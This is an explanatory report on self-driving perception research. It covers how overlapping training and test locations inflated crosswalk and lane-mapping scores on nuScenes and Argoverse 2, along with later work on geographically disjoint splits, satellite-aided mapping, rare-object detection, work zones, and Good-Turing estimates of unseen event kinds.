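In *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, a Swedish team from Chalmers University of Technology and the driving-software company Zenseact measured how much the locations in training and evaluation data overlap. Developers of online-mapping models usually report results on a dataset's validation set, which is kept out of training. In nuScenes, 79.4% of validation frames lie within 5 m of a training frame, and in Argoverse 2, 45.0% do. For the datasets' separate test sets, the shares are 85.5% and 41.9%, respectively.

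The usual mapped area is 60 m long, so if two frames face the same way from points 5 m apart along a road, their maps share 55 m, or 92% of the area. A model trained on one frame has already been trained on most of the correct map for the other.

The overlap arose because the makers of nuScenes and Argoverse 2 split recordings into training and test sets without separating them by location. They were mainly thinking of tasks such as detecting vehicles and people, which have usually moved by the next visit. The split works for those tasks but not for crosswalks, which stay in place. The nuScenes recordings cover only about 5 km² of Boston and Singapore, so the cars passed the same places repeatedly. Argoverse 2 covers 17 km² in six cities. The first Argoverse dataset, from 2019, did keep training and test areas separate.

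With so much overlap, a model can score well either by interpreting the markings in front of it or by recognising the place from buildings and traffic signs and reproducing the map it learned there. The second method is localisation, which explains the study's title. In a new city, a car can only interpret the markings.

### Dividing the data by place

The Swedish team made two kinds of geographically disjoint splits, called Near and Far, in which test places do not appear in the training data.

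For the Near split, the researchers marked out regions of each city by hand and put about 70% of the frames into training, 15% into validation and 15% into testing. Every city appears in all three sets. The researchers also balanced residential, commercial and industrial districts across the sets, because road layouts vary between them. In Boston's Seaport, for example, industrial and residential blocks differ in lane width and in how often crosswalks occur. If the test set had been mostly industrial roads, its scores would have reflected the change in district type as well as the change in streets.

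When a nuScenes drive crossed from one region into another, the team split it at the border, so about 1% of the validation and test frames still lie within 5 m of a training frame, but this hardly affects the results. When the team removed every frame within 60 m of a training frame, the mAP of MapTR, a 2022 model that many later ones build on, changed by no more than 0.1.

On Argoverse 2, the Far split tests models in cities missing from their training data. The team tested once on Miami, once on Pittsburgh and once on the other four cities together, training each time on the remaining cities. On nuScenes, the Far split holds out districts of Singapore but keeps other Singapore streets in the training data, so it does not test models in a completely new city.

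### How far crosswalk scores fall

The table gives MapTR's AP on the validation sets. The team trained the model afresh for each split.

| | nuScenes, original | nuScenes, Near | Argoverse 2, original | Argoverse 2, Near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswalks | 43.0 | 14.4 | 63.7 | 46.6 |
| Lane dividers | 51.0 | 16.0 | 64.0 | 50.0 |
| Road boundaries | 52.6 | 26.7 | 63.2 | 47.5 |
| mAP | 48.8 | 19.0 | 63.6 | 48.0 |

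When tested in places it wasn't trained on, MapTR loses two thirds of its crosswalk average precision (AP) on nuScenes and just over a quarter on Argoverse 2. Changing the lifting method, which converts camera images into a bird's-eye view, makes little difference. With two alternative methods, crosswalk AP on nuScenes still fell from 40.2 to 17.5 and from 45.4 to 18.0.

The exact size of the nuScenes drop is uncertain. On the Near split's test set, MapTR scores only 5.9 on crosswalks, although its mAP of 19.7 is slightly higher than on the validation set. Each set comes from a small part of a 5 km² area, so it probably contains few distinct crosswalks, and one district with unusual markings could shift the score a lot. On Argoverse 2, the scores on the two sets are closer, at 46.6 and 50.9.

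MapTR's crosswalk AP fell further in new cities. In the three Far tests on Argoverse 2, it was 34.7, 40.2 and 43.3. The average of 39.4 was about seven points lower than on new streets in familiar cities. On nuScenes, MapTR scored 11.1 and 5.9.

Every model the team retrained, not just MapTR, did worse on the Near split, by an average of more than 35 mAP on nuScenes and 12 on Argoverse 2. MapTRv2, MapTR's successor, fell from 72.7 to 26.2 mAP on the nuScenes test sets, and adding lidar did not prevent a similar drop.

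### Signs of memorisation

A lower score could also mean that the new test streets are harder, so the team looked for more direct evidence of memorisation.

One sign is that models draw features missing from their camera images. In these tests, MapTR uses only images from a single moment, with no record of earlier frames. In one nuScenes scene, the version trained on the original split correctly drew the edge of a side road that appears in none of the six camera images. It also drew a lane divider hidden by trucks and barriers. In another scene, it drew crosswalks hidden by oncoming vehicles.

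The version trained on the Near split missed these hidden features, but it marked some lane dividers close to the car that are visible in the images and missing from the dataset's map. The scoring rule counts those as false alarms, although they suggest the model was responding to the paint.

These examples are suggestive, but the researchers selected them, and roads are regular enough that a model could guess some features correctly. The researchers concede that in one Argoverse 2 scene, the model could have inferred a hidden lane line from the width of the road and the other markings.

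The result of one training experiment is harder to explain any other way. Developers normally train on the nuScenes frames that have object labels, two per second. The cars also recorded images in between, and the HD map provides labels for those too because it covers the whole area. The team used them to train MapTRv2 on four times as many frames in about the same number of training steps. The extra frames add no new streets but show the same streets from more positions, every 1.25 m instead of every 5 m when the car is moving at 36 km/h.

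The extra frames raised mAP by as much as 24.9 points on the original split, but by at most 0.7 on the Near split. Closely spaced views of familiar streets help a model a lot in reproducing those streets but barely help it map others.

The leak also distorted design choices. On the original nuScenes split, training MapTRv2 to estimate depth as a side task had raised its mAP from 56.6 to 59.8, but on the Near split the team found no significant benefit. The lifting method that MapTR's developers had judged best was no longer ahead. But the models ranked in much the same order, so scores on the older benchmark were still a rough guide to which designs were better.

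### Newer models on disjoint splits

Later papers use either the Near split or another disjoint split, which *StreamMapNet* introduced. Both keep nearly all the nuScenes test places out of training. *MapLightning* reports that 2.1% of validation frames in the StreamMapNet split still lie within 5 m of a training frame, compared with 0.9% in the Near split. The two splits put different streets in the validation set, so a model's score on one cannot be compared with another model's score on the other.

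The next table gives crosswalk AP on nuScenes for the usual 60 m by 30 m area. Scores are comparable only within a column, and even those come from models with different training schedules. MapTracker uses only cameras and combines information from up to 20 past frames. PriorDrive also receives an ordinary navigation map, an HD map with errors, and local maps from earlier drives. Its scores come from its developers' own paper.

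| Model | Input besides cameras | Original split | StreamMapNet's split | Near split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapTracker | none | 80.0 | 45.9 | 31.3 |
| MambaMap | none | 66.6 | 40.2 | not reported |
| MapLightning | none | 76.5 | 49.6 | 41.0 |
| PriorDrive | stored maps | 78.0 | 44.7 | not reported |
| ReSMap | satellite images | 91.5 | 69.5 | not reported |

Later models also show the drop that the Swedish team found. MapTracker and PriorDrive each lose more than 40% of their crosswalk AP on StreamMapNet's split. PriorDrive's stored maps give it no visible advantage on crosswalks there, since MapTracker scores slightly higher with cameras alone.

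Scores on the original split can also lead someone choosing a crosswalk detector for a new city to pick the weaker model. On crosswalks, MapTracker scores 3.5 points higher than MapLightning on the original split but 9.7 points lower on the Near split. MapLightning's developers retrained MapTracker for the Near split with its official code, so a less favourable training setup could explain some of the 9.7-point gap.

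Which of the two disjoint splits is harder depends on the model. MapTracker does better on StreamMapNet's split than on the Near split, but MapTR does worse, scoring 6.4 on crosswalks compared with 14.4 on the Near split. This is another reason to treat a single crosswalk score on nuScenes with caution.

Models have nonetheless become much better at mapping unfamiliar streets. On the Near split's validation set, crosswalk AP rose from MapTR's 14.4 to MapLightning's 41.0, and memorised streets cannot explain that gain. Some of it comes from using several frames. In its developers' tests, MapLightning scored 35.1 with only the current frame and 41.0 when it also used three earlier ones, half a second apart. Earlier frames may show a crosswalk that a bus now hides. With five earlier frames, the score fell to 39.4.

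### How common disjoint testing has become

Recent papers differ in which splits they use. MapLightning's developers use the Near split as their main test and put results for the other two in an appendix, but they keep the original split for detecting vehicles and other moving objects. *ReSMap* and *D2HDMap* both rely mainly on StreamMapNet's version. In *MambaMap*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report results on the original splits first, then add a disjoint test. They ran all their design experiments on the original nuScenes split, including those that set how many past frames the model stores. The Swedish team's results suggest that design choices made this way may not carry over to new streets.

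Some developers report no results on disjoint splits. MapLightning's team found none on StreamMapNet's split for MapTRv2 or for DAMap, a 2025 model, and had to retrain both for the Near split. DAMap's crosswalk AP fell from 58.5 on the original split to 17.1 on the Near split. For SparseMeXt, also from 2025, the team found no public code and no results on either disjoint split, so the published figures don't show how well it handles unfamiliar streets.

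These papers are too few to show what share of the field has switched to disjoint testing, but they show that it was well established by 2026 and had not replaced the older test. A crosswalk score published without the name of its split is therefore hard to interpret.

### Why a view from above helps

ReSMap leads MapTracker by 69.5 to 45.9 on StreamMapNet's split, and its developers examined how much each source of images contributes. In an early version of the model, separate branches made predictions from the cameras, from the satellite image and from both combined. Their AP on the same split was as follows.

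| Branch | Crosswalks | Lane dividers | Road boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 11.0 | 17.2 | 38.6 |
| Satellite | 17.8 | 2.7 | 9.7 |
| Mixture | 58.0 | 11.5 | 4.6 |

The branches competed during training, and each specialised in what it did best, so their low scores do not show how well a camera-only or satellite-only model would do. Still, the satellite branch beat the camera branch only on crosswalks, and combining the images improved scores for crosswalks far more than for any other feature.

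Geometry probably explains much of this. The satellite images the developers used for nuScenes have pixels as small as 15 cm, like the aerial photographs of Massachusetts, so a crosswalk is equally clear however far it is from the car. A typical lane line is only 10 to 15 cm wide, which is a pixel at most. The model also doesn't need to convert the satellite images to a top-down view, since they already have the same layout as the map it must draw. The car's cameras add current, close-up detail that helps the model place the outline accurately.

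Lidar does not help models detect crosswalks the way it helps them detect road boundaries, because paint is flat. ReSMap's developers retrained MapTRv2 and DAMap with both cameras and lidar. On StreamMapNet's split, DAMap scored 66.1 on road boundaries, the best of any model they tested, but only 19.2 on crosswalks. MapTRv2 scored 61.7 on road boundaries and 18.8 on crosswalks.

ReSMap receives a satellite image of the test street, so its score does not show that cameras alone can find crosswalks in a new place. But the model still has to find the crosswalk in a picture it never trained on, so its result is better evidence of generalisation than a score from a model that receives a map with the crosswalks already drawn.

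The nuScenes results also benefited from carefully aligned satellite images. For Argoverse 2, ReSMap's developers used ordinary Google Maps images taken several years before or after the drives and did not correct their alignment. On StreamMapNet's split of that dataset, ReSMap scored 77.3 on crosswalks and MapTracker 70.0, a lead of 7.3 points compared with 23.6 on nuScenes. The time gap may be part of the reason, but MapTracker's higher score on this split also left less room for improvement. A version of ReSMap that uses only the current frame scored 69.2, slightly below MapTracker.

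Some weaknesses remain untested. Satellite images, like stored maps, can become outdated. Tunnels, tree cover and tall buildings can also hide the road from above, and ReSMap reports finding no public driving data for testing such places.

### When cameras fail

The satellite image is already stored in the car, so it remains available when a camera stops working. ReSMap's developers designed the model to use it as a backup. At each point $x$ on the top-down grid, it combines the two sets of image features in proportion to how confident each branch is:

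$$F(x) = \frac{r_{\text{cam}}(x)\,F_{\text{cam}}(x) + r_{\text{sat}}(x)\,F_{\text{sat}}(x)}{r_{\text{cam}}(x) + r_{\text{sat}}(x)}$$

Here $F_{\text{cam}}$ and $F_{\text{sat}}$ are the features from the two sources. Each branch makes a rough prediction of the road features, and $r_{\text{cam}}$ and $r_{\text{sat}}$ are the branches' highest confidence scores, from 0 to 1, for any map class at that point. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) When the cameras fail, their confidence falls and the satellite image counts for more. In places with map features, average camera confidence fell from 0.751 to 0.166 when all six cameras failed, while satellite confidence stayed at 0.473. By those averages, the cameras' share of the mixture drops from about 61% to 26%.

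The developers then replaced camera images in StreamMapNet's split of nuScenes with black ones. The scores below are mAP because the paper does not report most of these results by class.

| Model | All cameras working | Front camera lost | Three front cameras lost | All six lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapTracker (cameras only) | 40.3 | 23.0 | 10.8 | 0.1 |
| DAMap (with lidar) | 39.4 | 35.8 | 34.2 | 29.2 |
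| ReSMap, with past frames | 54.9 | 50.3 | 45.1 | 32.9 |
| ReSMap, current frame only | 47.3 | 44.2 | 42.6 | 40.1 |

When every camera is blacked out, the simpler version of ReSMap maps the road about as well as MapTracker does with all its cameras working. The version that uses past frames is more accurate in normal conditions, but its accuracy drops more when all the cameras fail. The developers found that bad data from the failed cameras builds up in its short history of camera features.

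The only crosswalk figures come from the early version with separate branches. Losing the three front cameras cut its crosswalk AP from 67.8 to 58.0 and its road boundary score from 51.0 to 22.1. The satellite image seems to protect crosswalk detection best, consistent with the branch results. A car that has lost all its cameras still has to stop, because a stored image can't show whether someone is on the crosswalk, but the satellite image could help it choose where to stop.

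Scores can also drop when a camera is only knocked slightly out of position. Its images are still clear, but most models need the camera's exact position and angle for lifting. The MapLightning paper simulated such errors on the Near split. The largest simulated shift cut MapTRv2's mAP on nuScenes from 26.7 to 7.5. MapLightning does not use these camera measurements, so its score did not change.

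### Larger datasets and stored maps

The drops on nuScenes may reflect the dataset's small size rather than a flaw in current methods. The Swedish team concludes that nuScenes is inadequate for training such models, and results on Argoverse 2 support this. MapLightning's crosswalk AP on Argoverse 2 is 78.5 on the original split, 72.8 on StreamMapNet's split and 63.9 on the Near split, the strictest of the three. It therefore keeps 81% of its original score on the strictest split, compared with only 54% on nuScenes. Yang and colleagues' model loses only 6 points on StreamMapNet's split of Argoverse 2, falling from 65.4 to 59.4.

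The difference most likely comes from the variety of places, since Argoverse 2 covers more than three times the area of nuScenes, although the two datasets also differ in cameras and cities. The number of frames does not explain it. When the Swedish team used only every fourth frame of Argoverse 2, the training set shrank to roughly 28,000 frames, about the size of the nuScenes one. On the original splits, MapTRv2 then scored almost the same on road boundaries in both datasets, 63.6 and 63.7. On the Near splits, it scored 48.2 on Argoverse 2 but only 32.6 on nuScenes.

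Another experiment by the Swedish team supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. They added the Near split's validation streets to the training data and scored the models on the test streets. On nuScenes, MapTRv2's crosswalk AP rose from 14.8 to 18.6 and MapTR's from 5.9 to 6.8. On Argoverse 2, MapTR's rose from 50.9 to 52.0, but MapTRv2's fell from 55.6 to 53.4.

Companies have far more varied driving data than nuScenes provides. Its 1,000 scenes total about five and a half hours of driving, while Waymo has driven 200 million driverless miles. Some of those miles repeat the same streets, and the total doesn't show how much Waymo uses for training. Even so, MapTR's 14.4 is not a reliable estimate of how a robotaxi performs in a new district. The disjoint splits show that a method can fail to generalise from 5 km² of streets, but they don't show whether it would still fail with more.

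Robotaxi companies often map a city before offering rides there, so their cars rarely have to find a crosswalk without a map. *D2HDMap*, by a team at the carmaker Nissan, shows the benefit and risk of relying on one. On StreamMapNet's split of nuScenes, a model scored 63.9 on crosswalks with the dataset's own HD map and 23.7 when the researchers removed the map at test time.

The researchers suspect that the model learned to copy the map instead of interpreting the images, since the map already contained the crosswalks the model was supposed to find. The map also had no errors, so they did not test what happens when a map omits a new crosswalk, the case that matters most on a real street. Removing the whole map is a cruder test, but it shows that a model can score high with a map and still perform poorly without one.

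The Nissan team's design uses only a rough map of driving lines, which avoids most of this dependence but does little to help the model detect crosswalks. Crosswalk AP was 22.9 without the map, slightly higher than with it. The model also needs accurate data on the car's position and heading. A typical heading error of 2.5 degrees reduced mAP from 44.8 to 37.3, even after training with such errors.

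A car that finds a crosswalk on a correct map serves passengers and pedestrians as well as one that sees the paint. But its success is weaker evidence against Marcus, whose claim is about how a model performs when it hasn't been given the answer. So far, results on nuScenes fit his prediction, with most camera-based models losing a third or more of their crosswalk AP in unseen places. Vance's prediction fits better on Argoverse 2, where several models keep about three quarters or more.

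### A test that could decide it

The deciding experiment would vary only the number of training cities. Researchers would train the same camera-only model on two, five, 20 and 100 cities, using the same total number of frames each time. They would test each version on new recordings from streets it had trained on and from cities it had never seen, and report crosswalk scores separately from those for other road features. The cities would need similar crosswalks, or enough variety that one unusual marking style could not determine the result.

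If the gap between familiar and new streets shrank towards zero as cities were added, the small size of the dataset would explain the collapse on nuScenes. If the gap levelled off well above zero, Marcus's explanation would be much harder to dismiss.

A robotaxi company could run a version of this test whenever it expands. Before loading its map of a new city, it could send cars there with safety drivers and record which crosswalks the cars detect from their sensors alone. It could then do the same on streets where it already operates, with the map switched off. The most useful figure would be the share of crosswalks that the cars detect early enough to stop, which AP does not measure.

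## Whether more data closes the gap on rare things

Adding cities to the training data should help cars detect crosswalks, because every city has plenty of them. It may do little to help them recognize a truck hidden under the trees it is carrying, because a fleet can drive for years and hardly ever encounter one.

### Why detectors miss rare things

A detector learns what an object looks like from labelled examples, and it needs varied ones to separate essential traits from accidental ones. An arrow board, for example, is a panel of lights that directs traffic out of a closed lane. If every arrow board in the training data stands on a yellow trailer in sunshine, the detector may miss one on a grey trailer in the rain. For many road features, hardly any examples exist. *ROADWork Dataset* (Ghosh, Tamburo and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 19 of the 1,000 scenes in the nuScenes driving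 dataset include a work zone.

The training procedure adds to the problem. It adjusts the model to reduce the average error over all labels, which can be split by class:

$$L = \sum_c \frac{N_c}{N}\,\bar{e}_c$$

Here $N_c$ is the number of labels for class $c$, $N$ is the total number of labels and $\bar{e}_c$ is the average error on that class. The most common class in nuScenes has 10,000 times as many labels as the rarest, so cutting the average error on the rarest class by 1 lowers $L$ only as much as cutting it on the most common class by 0.0001. Engineers can give rare examples more weight or repeat them, but the model then trains repeatedly on the same few pictures and may memorise them.

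Many detectors also have a closed label set, a fixed list of classes. If arrow boards aren't on the list, the detector can only mislabel them or treat them as background. Open-vocabulary detectors have no fixed list; the user types the name of an object, and the model searches for parts of the image that match the words. This helps only if the training data connected those words with pictures of the object.

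### New objects and new conditions

Engineers use the term "corner cases" for situations that a driving system fails to handle, and they have usually catalogued them by example, such as an unfamiliar animal, fog, or a pedestrian stepping out from behind a car. In *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) argue that such catalogues mostly reflect what people find difficult. One catalogue lists a traffic jam as an anomaly, although BMW and Daimler sell systems that drive by themselves only in traffic jams.

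Like Koopman, they define such a case by what the training data covers, but they put the definition in mathematical form. Let $P_D(x, y)$ be the probability of a sensor reading $x$ with label $y$ in that data. A new observation $(\tilde{x}, \tilde{y})$ is a corner case if

$$P_D(\tilde{x}, \tilde{y}) \approx 0$$

Corner cases can be semantic or co-variate. In a semantic corner case, an otherwise ordinary picture contains a new kind of object that the training data has no label for. In a co-variate corner case, the objects are familiar but the whole picture is unusual, for example because of fog or darkness. Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, has no bad weather or aeroplanes, so for a model trained on it, an aeroplane on the road would be a semantic case and an ordinary car in a blizzard would be a co-variate case.

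By this definition, a crosswalk in heavy rain is a co-variate case for a model trained only in dry weather. A school bus with its stop arm out is a semantic case for a model trained only on buses with the arm folded, because the definition includes new variants of known categories. Engineers can often handle unusual conditions by altering pictures they already have, since a crosswalk with artificial rain added is still a crosswalk. A new object requires new pictures and perhaps a new label.

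It also follows that a corner case stops being one once engineers add enough data on it. Data therefore resolves corner cases one at a time almost by definition, but a model can still fail on something in its training data. "Approximately zero" also needs interpreting, because any exact image has a probability close to zero. In practice, Schmidt and colleagues measure how close a new image's features are to those of training images, and someone has to choose the cut-off.

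Their definition fits perception better than it fits decisions. Their example is driving slowly past parked cars because a child might run out. The cars and the street are familiar, and the child isn't visible yet, so nothing in the picture is unusual. Koopman's pedestrian with a hand on a stop sign is a similar problem.

### Five hundred synthetic trucks

The clearest evidence that targeted data works comes from trucks hauling trees. *M4World* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese delivery company Meituan and two research institutions, reports fewer than five clips of such trucks in hundreds of thousands of hours of driving. From behind, the branches hide almost the whole vehicle, so it looks nothing like an ordinary truck.

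The team had trained a video generator on about 40,000 ten-second clips of driving. It produces matching views from several cameras along with lidar scans. For each object, a user can specify a position, class, reference picture and written description. At first the generator could not reliably draw rare objects, so the researchers trained it further on an equal mix of rare and ordinary clips. They trained only a small set of added weights, because retraining the whole model on a handful of clips can make its output less varied and harder to control.

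They then generated 500 ten-second clips of tree-hauling trucks and trained a detector twice, once on 50,000 real clips and once on the same clips plus the synthetic ones.

| Training data | Detection rate, tree-hauling trucks | mAP, ordinary test set |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 real clips | 1.0% | 66.7 |
| 50,000 real and 500 synthetic clips | 69.7% | 66.8 |

The detector went from finding one of the 99 labelled boxes in the truck test set to finding 69. The synthetic clips made up only 1% of the larger training set, and the detector did no worse on ordinary traffic.

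The test is small, with 99 boxes, and may include only a few different trucks because one truck can supply many boxes. Cheng and colleagues don't specify whether those trucks also appeared in the clips used to tune the generator. If they did, the detector may have learned to recognise those particular trucks. The team also didn't try repeating the few real clips, which would have shown how much the generator contributed.

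Even if the result holds up fully, it took a lot of work to cover one kind of vehicle. Someone had to notice that the detector missed tree-hauling trucks, and the team then had to find clips, tune the generator and retrain the detector. The researchers also tried a shortcut that needs no real clips. They edited a photograph to replace a bus with a tree-hauling truck or a cement mixer, and had a version of the generator continue the scene as video. An engineer would still have to think of each rare vehicle to add. The researchers showed examples of the output but did not test whether it improved detection.

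### Work zones

A work zone is harder to cover with data than an unusual truck, because it combines cones, barriers, machines, workers and temporary signs in a different layout each time. Ghosh and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University collected 7,416 images of work zones in 18 US cities. They took about a third while driving around Pittsburgh and picked the rest from existing road videos. Nearly all show daylight and good weather. They labelled 15 classes of object and, for a harder test, divided the temporary signs into 49 classes by the picture on them.

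The table compares Mask R-CNN, an older design that the team trained on the new images, with two open-vocabulary detectors used without further training. AP is averaged over overlap (IoU) thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so imprecise outlines lower it a lot.

| Model | AP, 15 object classes | AP, 49 sign classes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSeeD, general data | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| Detic, general data | 4.2 | 1.1 |
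| Mask R-CNN, work-zone data | 29.9 | 17.6 |
| Mask R-CNN, work-zone data with copy-paste | 30.4 | 25.0 |

The two general models could search for any object by name but still missed most of these work-zone objects. Both relied on a network trained on 400 million image-text pairs, and the researchers suspect that the text contained little about work zones. Being able to search for any name therefore did not make up for missing examples. The two models predate 2025, so their scores may not represent what general detectors can do now.

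The last row shows results for copy-paste, which cuts objects out of some training images and pastes them into others. It added only half a point on the broad object classes but more than seven on the signs, where many classes have few examples. It didn't help with small signs, the ones a car sees while it has plenty of time to react.

Xie, Rößle and colleagues (2026) later raised the scores in *WorkIng* by training a newer detector, Mask DINO, on the same images, reaching an AP of 38.0. Adding synthetic work zones from a driving simulator raised it to 43.2. Training on the synthetic images alone gave only 5.7, so simulated cones and barriers helped only when combined with real ones.

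Training a detector on work-zone images also helps engineers find more of them. Ghosh and colleagues searched BDD100K, a large driving dataset, for images with at least three work-zone objects of at least two kinds that filled at least a tenth of the picture. Detic returned 32 images, about half of which showed work zones. The detector trained on work zones returned 411, of which 85% did. It also found work zones in European and Asian images from another dataset, although all its training images were American.

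It still did worse in places it had not trained on, as crosswalk models do. Barriers, signs and police cars differ between cities. The team trained detectors on one city and adapted them to the others using unlabelled images. These detectors did worse than a model that had labels from every city. At the loosest overlap limit, their AP was 5.4 points lower for cones and 20.7 points lower for vertical panels, the upright striped markers that line a closed lane. The team says labelling work zones in every large city is impractical, since more than 500 cities have over a million people.

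In the German study, Xie and colleagues measured how much different kinds of training data contribute. They recorded 32 km of driving on and around a motorway work zone and tested three detectors there. The figures are daytime mAP on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Training data | Lidar only | Cameras only | Lidar and cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 45 | 11 | 8 |
| Synthetic work zones | 13 | 1 | 14 |
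| Real work zone | 76 | 37 | 75 |
| Real work zone and ordinary driving | 78 | 37 | 79 |
| All three | 79 | 41 | 83 |

Real data from the work zone makes by far the largest difference, but the difference would probably be smaller at another site. The training and test clips come from the same stretch of road, about 6 to 7 km long, so the models in the table's last three rows had already trained on that site's barriers and layout. The same kind of overlap inflated crosswalk scores on the original nuScenes split. The averages also include ordinary cars and trucks, so some of the gap is unrelated to roadworks.

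Better detection would solve only part of the problem. In one recording in the ROADWork collection, a worker turns a sign from "STOP" to "SLOW" as a truck passes, much as in Koopman's example, and the car has to understand that it can now go. Planners trained on ordinary driving also did poorly in the simulated work zones of *Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026), even though they received the true position of every object.

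### General models on rare scenes

Vision-language models take images and text as input and produce text. They learn from a huge range of material, so they might recognise a parade or a flag-waving worker without any driving data that shows one. If they could also work out how the car should respond, gaps in driving datasets would matter much less.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *nuReasoning*, tested this on 20-second clips recorded by Motional's self-driving cars in Las Vegas, Pittsburgh, Los Angeles and Boston. They selected only clips in which something unusual changed how the car drove, such as making it brake or change lanes. The full collection has 20,000 clips, and the test has 16,437 questions about clips kept out of training.

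The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions that each model answered correctly. The questions cover where things are, how they are moving, what the car should do, and how risky a different action would be. Fine-tuning means further training on the collection's training clips.

| Model | Position | Motion | Decision | Risk of alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.2 | 72.9 | 54.9 | 38.3 |
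| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.6 | 72.0 | 52.6 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.9 | 74.9 | 44.9 | 47.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuned | 93.3 | 92.5 | 74.4 | 83.4 |

Without fine-tuning, the models choose the right driving decision only about half the time. They do far worse at giving exact positions. Gemini 3.1 Pro placed objects accurately enough in 2.4% of cases, compared with 52.2% for the fine-tuned Qwen model. Predicting movement was harder still. Gemini never predicted a path that stayed within 1 m of the real one on average over five seconds, and the fine-tuned model did so only 0.2% of the time. *WorkDrive* (2026) describes a similar gap in work zones between a model's description of a scene and the exact path a car has to follow. Newer models were available by October 2026 and may do better.

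The team used Gemini 3.1 Pro to draft an explanation of each driving decision, then had experts check it. Before making corrections, the experts agreed with 84.7% of the drafts, and with 76.1% on the risk of alternative actions. The main results don't include a human score, and these figures can't replace one because reviewing a draft is easier than answering from scratch. The agreement rates suggest that the risk questions involve a good deal of judgement, and that some of the gain from fine-tuning may come from learning how the annotators use words such as "suboptimal".

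Gemini did much better at drafting the decision labels than at answering the decision questions, probably in part because it received the path the car went on to take when drafting, and a decision is easier to explain when the outcome is known.

Fine-tuning clearly helps with rare scenes, but the test doesn't show whether it helps with new kinds of scene. The team sorted every clip into a predefined type, such as work zones or poor visibility, and the fine-tuned models trained on clips from the same collection. A test clip may therefore show a work zone that the models haven't seen, but they have already trained on other work zones.

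Huang and colleagues also trained a model to plan the car's path and scored it from 0 to 100 on safety, progress, comfort and similarity to the recorded driver. Trained on an older collection of mostly ordinary driving, it scored 52.6 on the rare scenes. Training on the new clips raised this to 65.0, and adding the written explanations and risk labels raised it to 73.1. When the team limited work zones to 20% of the training clips, the score fell to 68.1. The limit also made the training set smaller, so part of the drop may come from having less data overall.

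Marcus wants driving systems to depend more on reasoning, and these results partly support him. Learning from explanations improved the planning, but having the model write out its reasoning before each decision did not. In a separate comparison, the version that wrote out its reasoning scored 70.2, while a version that trained on the same kind of explanations but planned directly scored 70.9. Writing the reasoning also increased the time per decision from 0.2 to 1.7 seconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 24 m in that longer time. All these scores come from recordings in which other road users never react to the planned path, so they don't show how either version would perform in live traffic.

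### How many kinds are still missing

All the rare things tested so far had been named before anyone collected data on them. Waymo, for example, has published 4,021 recordings of rare events that, according to *UniUGP* (2025), occur in less than 0.003% of daily driving. A collection like this can include only events that somebody recognised as unusual. Nobody can list the kinds that are still missing, but researchers can estimate how often they will turn up.

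The method is the Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. Suppose a fleet has logged $N$ encounters with unusual things and sorted them into kinds, and that $N_1$ of those kinds appear exactly once. Now remove one encounter at random and look for its kind in the rest of the log. The kind will be missing only if the removed encounter was its sole example, which is true of $N_1$ encounters out of $N$. The next encounter on the road is in almost the same position as the removed one, so

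$$P(\text{next encounter is of a new kind}) \approx \frac{N_1}{N}$$

The algebra confirms this. If kind $k$ has probability $p_k$, the next encounter is of that kind and all earlier ones are not with probability $p_k(1-p_k)^N$. The expected number of kinds seen exactly once is the sum of $N p_k(1-p_k)^{N-1}$ over all kinds. Therefore

$$P(\text{new}) = \sum_k p_k(1-p_k)^{N} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{E[N_1]}{N} = \sum_k p_k(1-p_k)^{N-1}$$

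The two sums differ only by a factor of $1-p_k$ in each term. This factor is almost 1 for rare kinds, and both terms are close to zero for common kinds.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the log has 1,000,000 encounters and 200 kinds that appear exactly once. The chance that the next encounter is of a new kind is 200 in 1,000,000, or 1 in 5,000. A fleet with 300,000 encounters a day would meet about 60 new kinds a day, assuming few of them turn up twice on the same day.

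The estimate assumes that future driving will resemble the driving in the log, so it fails when the fleet enters a new city or drives through its first winter. It also assumes that encounters are independent. If 50 cars pass the same strange roadworks, the log records 50 encounters, and a layout that exists in only one place looks common. Finally, the car or a reviewer has to notice each new kind of thing. If the detector labels a truck hauling trees as a hedge and no reviewer catches the mistake, the truck isn't counted as a new kind.

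The estimate also depends on how finely people divide things into kinds. If a tree-hauling truck in the rain counts as a separate kind from one in sunshine, $N_1$ and the estimate both go up.

The car may still be unable to handle a kind that has appeared once before. Meituan's logs already contained a few tree-hauling trucks, but the detector found only one of the 99 boxes. The same reasoning can estimate how often the car meets kinds seen only once before. If $N_2$ kinds have appeared exactly twice, the chance that the next encounter is with such a kind is about $2N_2/N$. With an invented $N_2$ of 150, that adds 90 encounters a day to the 60 with new kinds.

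### What more data would have to show

As the log grows, the rate of new kinds depends on how $N_1$ changes. Suppose the log in the invented example grows tenfold, to 10 million encounters.

| Kinds seen once | Chance that the next is new | New kinds a day |
|---|---|---|
| 200 (unchanged) | 1 in 50,000 | 6 |
| 632 (grows with the square root of the log) | about 1 in 16,000 | 19 |
| 2,000 (grows in step with the log) | 1 in 5,000 | 60 |

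In the top row, ten times the data adds one nine of reliability for new kinds. In the middle row, each added nine takes a hundred times the data. In the bottom row, more data doesn't change how often the car meets something new. Karpathy's march of nines would be practical under conditions like the top row's, or perhaps the middle row's if data gets cheap enough. Koopman's heavy tail resembles the bottom row. Companies could settle much of this disagreement by publishing how many kinds they have seen only once, year by year, under a fixed definition of a kind.

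Marcus's argument depends more on what the car does when it meets something new. People also meet new things, and they usually manage. A car that handled nine in ten of the 60 new kinds safely would get six wrong a day, while one that handled one in ten would get 54 wrong. Marcus would expect the car to get most new kinds wrong, however long the log gets. Meituan's detector did fail almost completely on a kind of truck it had hardly trained on, but the researchers chose that truck because it was likely to cause trouble, so the result is weak evidence about new kinds in general.

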